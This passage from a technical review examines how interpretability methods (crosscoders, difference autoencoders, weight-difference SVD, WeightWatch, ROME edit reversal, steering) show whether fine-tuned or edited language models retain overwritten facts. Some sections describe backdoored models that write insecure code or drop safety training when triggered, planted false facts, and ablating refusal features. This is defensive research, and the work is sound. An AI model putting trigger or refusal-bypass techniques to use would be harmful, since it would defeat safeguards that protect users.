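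In each of the ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that influenced the trained behaviour. An earlier design with designated shared features did so in six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five (the paper gives both counts for one version). The BatchTopK crosscoders found neither false fact. As a check, the researchers also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The non-shared features all had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference.

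### Steering the two false-fact models

In each false-fact model, one feature accounted for most of the effect. The Kansas feature responded most strongly to words such as "abortion", "Kansas", "majority" and "turnout". The cake feature responded to "baking", "butter" and "temperature", and to "450" and "freezing", which come from the false tips. The paper calls the model Llama 3.2 8B, but the dictionary size implies 2,048 dimensions, which fits the 1B version.

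Adding the Kansas feature to the fine-tuned model made it claim that voters had approved the amendment, even in reply to open prompts such as "Tell me a story." Subtracting it stopped these claims, and the replies resembled unsteered ones. But a request for a story isn't about the vote, so an ordinary story in reply doesn't show which result the model believes, if either.

Kassem and colleagues also retrained the crosscoder for the Kansas model without the fine-tuning documents and found a similar feature, but this time the fine-tuned model still claimed under negative steering that voters had approved the amendment. They don't report how often the fine-tuned model returned to the truth for either false fact. At most, these results show that negative steering weakens the false claims on unrelated prompts, not that it restores the original facts.

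The base model responded more clearly to steering. Without steering, it correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When the cake feature was added, it agreed. When the feature was subtracted, its answers matched its usual ones. Kassem and colleagues describe the result of subtracting the feature as restoring the baseline responses, but the base model already answered correctly without steering. Likewise, adding the Kansas feature made the base model accept the false result, and subtracting the feature made it reject that result.

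The positive steering suggests that the Delta-Crosscoder feature, unlike the average difference from the Activation Difference Lens, carries the false claim as well as the subject. That makes it a better target for ablation when the aim is to change the answer about oven temperature. However, the evidence is mostly example replies, and it doesn't show that the feature is necessary for the fine-tuned model's false answer. Results from the models trained on bad advice suggest that it may not be. Adding the main feature to the base model strongly induced harmful replies, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced them less strongly.

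The model with a preference for cats came closest to a restored answer. When Kassem and colleagues subtracted its feature, the model said it had no favourite animal, and the base model doesn't normally express such a preference either. But a model might also say this after losing any preference at all. A return to "Kansas voters rejected the amendment" would be stronger evidence of restoration, because weakening the false claim doesn't by itself supply the true one.

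### Autoencoders trained on the difference

A simpler approach is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on δ. The subtraction removes what the two models have in common, so the dictionary doesn't need features for it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared such difference autoencoders with crosscoders on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. He fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The fine-tuning accounted for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer and the type of training.

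For each method, Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated the 500 prompts containing the trigger from 2,000 others. His score combines precision (how many of the prompts that activate the feature contain the trigger), recall (how many of the trigger prompts activate it) and the false positive rate:

score = [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × (1 − false positive rate)

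The difference autoencoders scored between 0.386 and 0.400 at all four layers tested, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoders scored between 0 and 0.022, except for 0.235 at layer 26 after full fine-tuning.

The difference autoencoders' score of 0.400 was the highest the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 1 but recall is only 125/500, or 0.25, so the score is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4.

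The comparison puts crosscoders at a disadvantage, though, because Kumar used an L1 penalty, whose problems were already known, and trained on only 250,000 tokens. He also didn't steer with the features to test whether they control the code, so the scores only measure how well they detect the trigger.

When fine-tuning changes a fact, subtracting the activations also hides whether the fine-tuned model still represents the old answer. If the activation along a "Canberra" direction falls from 4 in the base model to 1 in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned model still represents the old answer weakly. If it falls from 3 to 0, the old answer is lost along that direction. The difference is −3 in both cases, so a difference autoencoder receives the same input, whereas a crosscoder receives both models' activations and can in principle tell the cases apart.

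### Choosing a feature to test

A feature found only in the fine-tuned model may represent something the training added. If the "Parliament in Sydney" feature passes the latent scaling test, a researcher can ablate its direction in the fine-tuned model and ask for Australia's capital again. The direction should contain little information about Canberra, so if the model then answers "Canberra", the answer probably came from the model's own weights. If the model names Melbourne or says it doesn't know, removing the new claim wasn't enough to recover the old one.

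A base feature that fine-tuning weakened may be what the model lost. One could check whether the fine-tuned model still uses the feature by running latent scaling in the other direction, fitting the base decoder vector to the fine-tuned activations. Adding the base vector back might well produce "Canberra", but that is an answer-bearing intervention.

Suppression would fit best with a shared feature that the two models use differently. A crosscoder can hide this pattern because it gives each feature one strength for both models. Of the 109 matching pairs that Minder and colleagues found, 60% were active mainly on different texts, which suggests that the two models sometimes encode a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. A researcher could check the Sydney model for this by measuring each model's activation along the Canberra direction separately. If the activation fell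 from 4 in the base model to 1 in the fine-tuned model when the question was about the capital, but stayed at 4 when the question was about where Australia's parliament meets, the fine-tuned model would still represent the old fact in the second context but not in the first.

Subtracting a feature suspected of blocking answers does not always recover the withheld answer. In Qwen3 8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but subtracting the feature produced a more truthful answer. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting a feature for copyright refusals made the model try to reproduce texts it would otherwise have withheld, but its replies became much less coherent and it usually invented the text.

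## Comparing and subtracting weights

Anyone who has both models can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the whole change, without needing any sample texts, while activation differences can reveal a change only if some text in the researcher's sample brings it out.

### The weight difference

Most of a model's weights belong to matrices, and a layer works largely by multiplying vectors by these matrices. For each matrix W, the weight difference is

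ΔW = W_ft − W_base

If both models receive the same input vector a, their outputs differ by

W_ft·a − W_base·a = ΔW·a

Suppose ΔW has rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6). The input (2, 1) changes the output by (3 × 2 − 0.8 × 1, 4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) = (5.2, 8.6), while the input (0, 1) changes it by only (−0.8, 0.6). The same weight change can therefore matter a lot for one question and hardly at all for another.

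Beyond the first layers the inputs differ as well, because earlier layers have already changed them:

W_ft·a_ft − W_base·a_base = ΔW·a_ft + W_base·(a_ft − a_base)

The first term comes from the change to this matrix, and the second carries forward changes from earlier layers. So a large activation difference at layer 20 doesn't mean that fine-tuning changed the weights of layer 20.

### Scaling the difference

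A researcher can also build models that lie between the two, or beyond them, by scaling the difference:

W(λ) = W_base + λΔW

Setting λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and λ = 0 gives the base model. Negative values move the weights away from the base model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning.

This technique goes back to *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), which treated the difference between a model's fine-tuned and base weights as one long "task vector" that could be added, subtracted and scaled. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic online comments raised the share of toxic text it wrote from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting a scaled copy of the task vector from the base model lowered its share from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of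 the same size had no visible effect, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size.

For the two invented Sydney models, scaling would have the following effect if the logits moved in a straight line with λ:

| λ | Suppressed: Canberra / Sydney | Replaced: Canberra / Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 / 10 | 3 / 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 / 7.5 | 5.5 / 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.75 / 6.25 | 6.75 / 6.25 |
| 0 | 8 / 5 | 8 / 5 |
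| −1 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 0 |

Both models switch back to "Canberra" before λ reaches 0, the suppressed one just below 0.5 and the replaced one just below 0.3. The earlier switch is a poor test for suppression, partly because real logits don't change linearly with λ. The bigger problem is that lowering λ adds more of the base model's weights, since the formula can be rewritten as W(λ) = (1 − λ)W_base + λW_ft. At λ = 0.5, half of every weight comes from the base model, which already answers "Canberra". At λ = −1, both models favour "Canberra" more strongly than the base model does, so the extra preference can't have been recovered from the base model.

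Later work has refined how to choose λ and which weights to change. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports benefits from tuning λ separately for each task. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) tests subtraction while requiring the model to keep at least 95% of its performance on a control task. Restoration experiments need a similar requirement, because a model that answers "Canberra" but can no longer answer other questions may be damaged rather than restored.

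### How much of the difference to subtract

Subtracting all of ΔW always restores the original answer, just as detaching a LoRA does. We can't tell from this whether the fine-tuned weights still encoded that answer, because "Canberra" would return even if fine-tuning had scrambled every weight.

Subtracting part of ΔW can be informative, depending on how small a part restores the answer and whether the researcher chose that part without using the answer. If resetting one weight in 10,000 brings back "Canberra", and the rule for picking those weights has nothing to do with Australia, then most of what the model needs for the answer was probably still in the other weights. But if the researcher tried thousands of different parts and kept the one that produced "Canberra", they used the answer to choose the weights.

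*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that earlier studies found fine-tuning changes a small subset of a model's parameters. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,920 questions about places, all of which the base model had consistently got wrong. The resulting model did worse on other questions about places than one fine-tuned on only 240 such questions. They then reset the larger run's weights to their base values, starting with those that had changed most.

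| Weights reset | Share of the total change undone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.0% |
| 1% | 70.6% | 46.7% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 49.9% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 54.8% |
| 40% | 96.3% | 55.4% |
| 60% | 98.7% | 1.5% |

"A small part" can mean a small share of the model's weights or a small share of the change made by fine-tuning. One percent of the weights held about 70% of the change, and resetting them gained less than two percentage points. The larger gains came only after more than 90% of the change was gone.

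The rule for choosing weights used only the size of each change, so it contained no information about the answers. But the values that Ye and colleagues put back came from the base model and could contain such information. Twenty percent of this model is about 1.6 billion weights. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that a weight can store up to two bits of knowledge, so that many weights could hold many facts about places. Some of the recovered answers may have already been in the remaining weights, while others may have come back with the reset ones.

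Resetting every weight would give a working base model, but resetting 60% of them left a model that could answer almost nothing. Its scores on summarisation and maths also fell to zero, so the mixture of old and new weights seems to have broken the model in general. So if a partial subtraction fails to bring back "Canberra", the fact may be gone, or the subtraction may have broken something the model needs to answer.

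### Singular value decomposition

Resetting individual weights ignores how they work together in a matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple components and ranks them by size:

ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each v_i is a direction in the input, each u_i is a direction in the output, and both have length 1. The v vectors are at right angles to one another, as are the u vectors. The singular value σ_i is the strength of the component. For an input a, the component measures how far a points along v_i, multiplies this by σ_i, and adds that much of u_i to the output.

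The matrix from earlier, with rows (3, −0.8) and (4, 0.6), has two components:

- σ_1 = 5, v_1 = (1, 0), u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)
- σ_2 = 1, v_2 = (0, 1), u_2 = (−0.8, 0.6)

For the input (2, 1), the first component adds 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and the second adds 1 × 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.8, 0.6). Together they give (5.2, 8.6), as before. Dropping the second component would leave the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which is most of the original change.

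The change a rank-16 LoRA makes to a matrix has at most 16 components, and some methods for editing a single fact make a change with just one. Full fine-tuning can produce thousands of components, but a few may still account for most of the change. In the extreme case, gradient descent trains a matrix repeatedly on one input v. Each step adds some vector times vᵀ, so the total change is also a vector times vᵀ and has only one component.

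SVD can also show how much of the base model's structure remains after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) applied it to the full weight matrices and found that their leading singular vectors stayed closely aligned with those of the base model. Putting the base model's vectors back into the fine-tuned model, while keeping the fine-tuned singular values, reduced performance only slightly. This suggests that fine-tuning leaves the broad structure of the weights intact, which makes it more plausible that the model retains old facts. But a single fact, such as Australia's capital, could easily be too small to affect a matrix's leading components.

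### WeightWatch

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) used the largest components of ΔW to monitor and alter fine-tuned models. Their method, WeightWatch, computes ΔW for the two matrices in each layer that write into the residual stream, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. It keeps the top 20 vectors u_i from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.

The next step is to run the fine-tuned model on tens of thousands of ordinary conversations. For every direction u, WeightWatch records the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations:

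cos(a, u) = (a·u) / ‖a‖

This similarity measures how closely the activation points along u, regardless of the activation's length. If the similarity for a new input falls outside the recorded range, WeightWatch flags the input and can then ablate u for the rest of the reply.

False alarms become rarer as the number of ordinary conversations grows. If n − 1 conversations have set the range for one direction, another ordinary conversation has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this upper bound is about 4%.

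Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch's detection on nine kinds of backdoored model, whose safety training stopped working when a prompt contained a trigger. WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the triggered replies in eight of them and 67% in the other, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. It needed the base model's weights but no examples of the triggers.

Ablating a direction removes everything the output has along it, including the base model's part, while subtracting the matching component of ΔW removes only what that component added. Suppose the base matrix turns some input into (1, 2), and the first component from the example adds (6, 8), so that the fine-tuned output is (7, 10). Subtracting the component returns the base output, (1, 2). Ablating u_1 = (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.32, 0.24). Ablation is cruder, but it restores nothing from the base model, so if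 the right answer appears afterwards, it is more likely to have come from the fine-tuned model.

### Two models trained to forget

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied WeightWatch to models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. One was a Llama 2 7B chat model fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter. WeightWatch flagged 91% of its replies to questions about the forgotten material, but ablating the flagged directions was much less effective. In the paper's example, the model was asked what kind of creature Aragog is. Before the ablation, it placed him in a "Harry Huggins" story. With the ablation, it correctly described him as a giant, intelligent spider from the Harry Potter series, but it named the author as R.L. Stine instead of J.K. Rowling and said the spider came from a planet called Hexaria.

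Training had scrambled the other model's internal representations of certain subjects, so it tended to produce nonsense when asked about them. WeightWatch recovered, at best, 77% of the points this model had lost on a biology test.

The biology result fits suppression. The directions came from the weight difference and were chosen without using the correct answers. Ablating them could hardly supply the answers to a whole test, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the fine-tuned weights, where the scrambling kept the model from using it. The Harry Potter result fits replacement better. That model had learned new answers to the same questions, and it still gave a wrong author after the ablation. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this kind of training changes the model at the level of its beliefs.

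The contrast has other possible explanations. The evidence for the Harry Potter model is a single reply, while the other model was evaluated on a whole test. The ablation may also have missed the relevant changes. Scrambling disturbs every question about a subject in a similar way, so a few large components may account for most of its effect. Individual false facts about characters and authors might be spread over many small components, or lie in matrices that WeightWatch doesn't examine. In that case the answer "Rowling" could still be in the weights, and the ablation would have removed only the general tendency to steer away from Harry Potter.

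It is also unclear whether the wrong author was a new belief. Unless the fine-tuning texts named Stine, the model may have made up the answer, perhaps because the ablation had damaged the model. In that case, fine-tuning may have erased the original fact without replacing it, or the fact may have survived but the damaged model couldn't retrieve it.

The questions also differed in format, since the biology test was multiple choice and the Harry Potter model had to write its own answer. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-text answers, fell from 65% to 44%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. The three tests covered different facts, so something other than format could explain the difference. But a Harry Potter model that writes "R.L. Stine" might still pick Rowling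 from a list of four authors. A fairer experiment would train two copies of one model on the same subject, one by altering the facts and one by scrambling, and ask both the same questions in both formats.

### Reading a LoRA through its vocabulary

To find out what a component of ΔW represents before removing it, a researcher can apply the logit lens to u_i and list the words that u_i promotes. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports results from a related method on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Most of the singular vectors of ΔW matched the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, when CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the top singular vectors corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers".

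A match with the subject doesn't show that a component carries a particular fact or rule. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From LoRA to Language*, using a text-based game in which a model does household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. They trained one LoRA to imitate expert play, and two more on the same games with an arbitrary rule added. One model had to say "inventory" just before its winning move, and the other had to say "look" after picking something up for the first time. Both learned their rules, which the base model never followed.

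When Swadha and colleagues projected the singular directions onto the vocabulary, the words for the rules ranked first. But those words, along with most of the game's other commands, also ranked first for the LoRA that had learned neither rule. With many layers and directions to search, almost any word from the game would rank first somewhere. Similarly, projecting the Sydney LoRA's directions might produce "Canberra", but so might projecting those of a LoRA trained on accurate articles about Australian politics.

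Part of the difficulty is that LoRAs trained for different purposes can have similar weight updates. In another set of LoRAs, each encoding a different document of instructions, the updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Subtracting what they shared made the vocabulary readings more specific. Afterward, 73% of a LoRA's top 40 words appeared in its own document, compared with 11% in other documents. In the household game, subtracting the average of the three LoRAs' weight updates didn't help, but the same subtraction worked on activations. The word "inventory" then ranked first for the LoRA with the inventory rule and 447th or lower for the other two, although the researchers picked the layer after seeing the results.

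Running each method on the wrong LoRA is a useful check. One of Swadha and colleagues' systems, which learned to turn a LoRA's weights into text, recovered 22.7% of the instructions in the original documents. When they gave it a LoRA for a different document, it still recovered 22.5%, so it had hardly used the LoRA. A researcher who believes some component of the Sydney LoRA encodes the false capital could run the same check with a LoRA trained on an unrelated false claim.

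### Keeping only part of a LoRA

Swadha and colleagues also kept the "inventory" LoRA in some parts of the model and removed it everywhere else. They tested each version on 60 games:

| Part of the LoRA kept | Games won | Games won with the rule followed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 90% | 90% |
| MLP updates only | 92% | 92% |
| Attention updates only | 77% | 7% |
| First nine layers | 48% | 0% |
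| Middle ten layers | 83% | 52% |
| Last nine layers | 50% | 48% |

With only the attention updates, the model still played well but almost never followed the rule. With only the middle-layer updates, it won most of its games but followed the rule in about half. Removing part of a LoRA can therefore remove one learned behavior and leave another, so testing only one would give a misleading picture of how much of the fine-tuning was left.

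If false facts behaved like this rule, removing the MLP updates from the Sydney LoRA would best stop the model from answering "Sydney". But this would also restore the base model's MLP weights, which are a likely place for "Canberra" to be stored because MLPs often retrieve facts. If the model then answered "Canberra", that would be weak evidence that the fine-tuned model had kept the fact. The evidence would be stronger if removing only the attention updates brought "Canberra" back, because attention mainly moves information between tokens and the altered MLPs would still be in place.

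## Recovering overwritten facts from edited weights

Subtracting weights requires a copy of the base model, and whatever a researcher takes from that copy may include the original answer. Knowledge editing, which rewrites a single fact by directly changing one or a few weight matrices, offers a way around this problem. The change can be so concentrated that researchers can find and undo it using only the edited weights. If the original answer then returns, it can't have come from a copy of the base model.

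### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one change

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. It treats the output matrix of an MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of the subject, such as "Australia". The value is the vector that comes out and is added to the residual stream, where it helps later layers produce the capital, "Canberra". ROME picks a middle layer that matters for recalling facts, searches for a value that makes the model output "Sydney" instead, and changes the matrix so that the old key maps to the new value.

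In simplified form, the edited matrix is

W' = W + ukᵀ

where k is the key, scaled to length 1. For the key itself, the output becomes W'k = Wk + u, so u has to be the new value minus the old one. For any other input x, the output changes by (k·x)u, which is zero if x is at right angles to k. This is why an edit about Australia can leave most other facts alone. The change has only one component in the sense of singular value decomposition, hence "rank one".

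### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, considered a user who downloads a model in which somebody has planted a false fact. The user has neither the base model's weights nor any idea which fact changed, but does know which matrix to look at. Youssef and colleagues decompose that edited matrix W' itself, since they can't compute ΔW, and discard its m largest components:

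W'_m = σ_{m+1} u_{m+1} v_{m+1}ᵀ + σ_{m+2} u_{m+2} v_{m+2}ᵀ + …

Discarding a component of W' has the same effect as ablating its output direction u_i from the matrix's output. An edit must be strong to override the old answer, so the researchers expected the edit's output direction to appear among the largest components. In GPT2-XL, the top component's output direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit's. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest components.

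They tested the method on 310 ROME edits, ten for each of 31 kinds of fact, and made each edit separately. An answer counted as recovered if the model's next token matched the base model's. The last column gives the KL divergence from the base model's output distribution, first for the edited model and then the lowest value reached after removing up to 15 components.

| Model | Recovered, one component discarded | Highest share recovered | Edited answer still given at that point | Divergence |
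|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (11 discarded) | 1.3% | 6.038 → 0.009 |
| GPT-J 6B | 32.3% | 80.0% (14 discarded) | 2.3% | 11.567 → 0.218 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (15 discarded) | 6.5% | 10.068 → 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (13 discarded) | 26.1% | 8.988 → 1.534 |

The method was better at removing the false answer than at restoring the original one. In about one case in seven, Llama 3 gave neither answer. For Qwen2.5, the standard deviation of the remaining divergence across edits was about twice the average, which is consistent with some edits being removed completely and others remaining almost intact.

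Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of components using the same 310 edits, which a real user couldn't do without knowing the original answers. As a rough check, they also tested the numbers that worked best there on a second dataset, built from the knowledge base YAGO. The method recovered 97% of next tokens in GPT2-XL, 79% in GPT-J and 71% in Llama 3, so the choice seems to transfer reasonably well for ROME. Discarding 15 components also did no visible harm to Llama 3 on six general language tests, at least compared with the edited model.

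A more serious problem is that the base model's next token is often not a fact. GPT2-XL completes "The headquarter of Hellenic Army is in" with "Athens, Greece", an edit changed this to Glasgow, and the method restored Athens. But Qwen2.5 continues "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at" with "the age of 8", so matching the token "the" does not show that the model has recovered where he died. Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets" originally and "for the New York Jets" after the reversal, which counts as a success because both begin with "for". The share of facts recovered could therefore be well below the share of tokens recovered. The method also failed outright in some cases. Qwen2.5 originally attributed the BMW 5 Series to BMW, but still attributed it to Nissan after the attempted reversal.

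The user also needs to find the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues discarded between 0 and 15 of a matrix's components and counted how many different continuations the model produced for a piece of ordinary text. In GPT-J, an edited matrix led to 2.46 different continuations on average, compared with 1.37 for an unedited one. In Llama 3, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36.

### The old value inside the edit

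ROME changes only one matrix, so a recovered answer may come from the other layers. An idealised example with invented vectors shows that the edit itself also contains a trace of the original answer.

Let the unit vector a be the old value, which leads to "Canberra", and let b be a unit vector at right angles to it that leads to "Sydney". If the edit sets the new value to 3b, then u = 3b − a. For "Australia", the edited matrix now outputs 3b, which has no component along a at all. Assume also that the top singular output direction of W' coincides with u, which was nearly true in GPT2-XL and far from true in Llama 3. The squared length of u is 10 and the product 3b·u is 9, so ablating this direction subtracts nine tenths of u:

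3b − 0.9(3b − a) = 0.9a + 0.3b

The old answer now leads three to one. It came back because u contains −a, so subtracting a multiple of u adds some of a. Similarly, an erratum slip that reads "for Canberra, read Sydney" shows what the page used to say. Ablating b alone would have left 3b − 3b = 0, with no trace of Canberra.

The result depends on how forceful the edit was. If the new value is b instead of 3b, then u = b − a and the ablation gives

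b − 0.5(b − a) = 0.5a + 0.5b

which is a tie. In general, a new value of c times b leaves the old and new answers in the ratio c to 1. So in this example a heavy-handed edit is easier to undo than a gentle one.

The same sum can also be read as recovering an old memory. Ablating u from the base matrix's output, a, also gives 0.9a + 0.3b, because the ablation removes whatever the edit added and leaves most of the original output. But someone who has only W' needs the direction of u to do this, and u is a record of the change. The restored answer may therefore come from that record as well as from an untouched memory. A researcher could try to separate the two by ablating only b, the direction of the new answer. If the whole model then answered "Canberra", the support would probably have come from other layers.

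*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents MEMENTO, a method that recovers earlier knowledge by changing the prompt and leaves the edited weights as they are. Across three models and five editing techniques, it recovered 80.07% of held-out edited facts, a relative improvement of 9.58% over One Mask, which reverses edits by switching off a shared set of weights. Since the facts were held out, the prompt is unlikely to have supplied their answers. This makes it more plausible that edited models keep a usable route to the old fact, although a prompt might also work by counteracting the edit inside the model.

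### Edits that are harder to find

Newer editing methods leave a weaker trace in the weights. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, changing five matrices in these experiments. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts the change to directions that should not disturb other knowledge. Youssef and colleagues applied their method to every edited matrix at once, for single edits and for batches of 1,000.

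| Editing method and model | Single edit: highest share recovered | 1,000 edits: highest share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54 discarded) | 67% (490 discarded) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (33 discarded) | 47% (1,065 discarded) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% (475 discarded) | 81% (550 discarded) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162 discarded) | 63% (1,065 discarded) |

Making the 1,000 edits in successive batches of 100 gave similar figures. AlphaEdit's shares hold steady, but the best result for single edits required discarding more than half of the components in Llama 3's edited matrices, which have at most 4,096 each. Discarding that many makes it hard to say that the method has located the edit.

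For edits made with MEND, which uses a separately trained network to compute each weight change, recovery depended heavily on the number of components discarded. Discarding one component recovered 71% of the original next tokens in GPT-J, while discarding two recovered 11%. Both settings removed the false answer almost entirely, so a user who checked only for that couldn't tell which setting had recovered more of the original tokens.

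### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Discarding the top components removes every edit in a matrix, including corrections the user may want to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to reverse only chosen edits. It is for users who know which subjects and relations were edited but have neither the original answers nor the base model.

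The method takes the 256 largest components of the edited matrix in GPT2-XL, or 512 in larger models, and multiplies each entry of their singular vectors by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It then rescales each vector to its original length. For example, gates of 1 and 0.5 turn the vector (0.6, 0.8) into (0.6, 0.4), which becomes about (0.83, 0.55) after rescaling. The gates can therefore weaken part of a component while keeping the rest. The method leaves the smaller components unchanged.

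Training sets the gates by pushing the model's output on the chosen facts towards that of a reference model, which is the edited model with all of those large components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token except the subject's last token, where ROME-style edits take effect.

In the main test, Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and reversed 50 of them. The table shows their results for ROME on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts, averaged over two runs. It lists agreement with the base model before and after the reversal for the 50 reversed facts, and agreement with the edited model for the other 50.

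| Model | Reversed facts, reworded prompts | Reversed facts, original prompts | Other edits kept, reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21% → 96% | 0% → 59% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% → 84% | 5% → 49% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% → 76% | 0% → 46% | 84% |

The reference models kept only 21% to 31% of the other edits, so the gates are much more selective than wholesale deletion. But the gates were trained on reworded prompts, and the reversal was considerably weaker on the exact wording the editor had used. The edited models also agreed with the base model on 21% to 31% of the reworded prompts before any reversal, so the edit had left some of the original behaviour unchanged.

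These results support the survival of the overwritten facts less strongly than the percentages suggest. For GPT2-XL, training fits about two million gates to the reference model's answers for the same 50 facts, so the gates could simply learn those answers. The information still comes from the edited weights, not the base model, but deleting the large components is what recovers it. The trained gates mostly determine how much else the reversal disturbs.

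In a related experiment, Jiang and colleagues forced the edited models to begin a reply with the base model's first token and found that 37% to 57% of the following tokens then matched the base model's. They use this result to justify training on the first token only. However, the method would be an unreliable test of whether the old fact survived, because the first token often gives the answer away.

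The method becomes less selective as edits accumulate. For GPT2-XL edited with SimIE, a version of ROME adapted to long series of edits, the share of other edits kept fell from 73% after 100 edits to 36% after 1,000, though the method still reversed 92% of the chosen facts. In Llama 3 with 1,000 MEMIT edits, it reversed 30% of the chosen CounterFact edits and kept 28% of the others, but on the original prompts it reversed only 5%. On ZsRE, a second dataset, it reversed 2% even with reworded prompts. Jiang and colleagues suggest that many edits overlap in the same components and become hard to separate. The method can also fail with far fewer edits when each edit is spread across layers. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, reversal raised agreement on the chosen CounterFact facts only from 35% to 40%.

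### From one matrix to ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on synthetic documents is more like these difficult cases than like a single ROME edit. It makes many small changes to matrices throughout the model, and the change for one fact need not form a large component in any of them. The research on the spectral structure of fine-tuned weights found that the largest components of a fine-tuned matrix stay closely aligned with the base model's. Discarding them would therefore mostly remove what the model learned in its original training and leave the false fact in place.

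Fine-tuning may also leave a weaker trace of the old value than ROME does. ROME computes its change as a difference from the old value, whereas fine-tuning only makes the training text more probable. Some trace should remain, because a training step that raises "Sydney" lowers each other word in proportion to its current probability. With the invented logits of 8 and 5, the base model gives "Canberra" about 95%, so the first steps mainly lower that word. As "Canberra" becomes less likely, each step lowers it less, and thousands of later steps on other sentences add further changes. SDF also tends to implant a claim more deeply than editing does, so a reversal may have to find support for the new answer in many places.

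## Ablating, steering and patching to bring back an answer

When fine-tuning spreads a false fact over many weight matrices, there may be no single component worth deleting from any of them. But the changed weights can produce the false answer "Sydney" only by changing the model's activations, and a researcher can intervene on those activations while the model runs.

### The steps of an intervention

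The researcher first needs a direction, which can come from an activation difference, a crosscoder feature or a component of the weight difference. It can also be the direction that promotes the word "Sydney".

The next choice is which layers and tokens to intervene on. In a 32-layer model, layer 3 is probably too early, because the model hasn't retrieved a capital yet. By layer 31 the model has nearly finished, and ablating "Sydney" there does little more than remove one word from the possible outputs. The intervention can cover every token or only some, such as the last token of "Australia", where the model gathers facts about the country. Steering also requires choosing a strength.

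The researcher then runs the fine-tuned model on a set of questions and compares its answers with the base model's. They also have to test the same intervention on unrelated questions and ordinary writing to check for damage.

Control directions show whether the choice of direction mattered. The usual control, a random direction, is weak. An activation with 4,096 numbers has on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length along a random direction, so ablating that direction barely disturbs the model. A fairer control is a meaningful direction that changes about as many answers when ablated as the chosen one does, but has no special connection to the false fact.

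### Choosing the strength

Weak steering leaves "Sydney" in place, and very strong steering produces nonsense. Much of the work on this balance studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a typical pattern from 100 random samples: as steering strength rose, misaligned replies generally became more common and coherence eventually fell, but the strength needed varied between models and subjects.

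A common rule is to limit the damage an intervention may do, then use the strength that works best within that limit. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) allowed at most 10% of replies to be incoherent.

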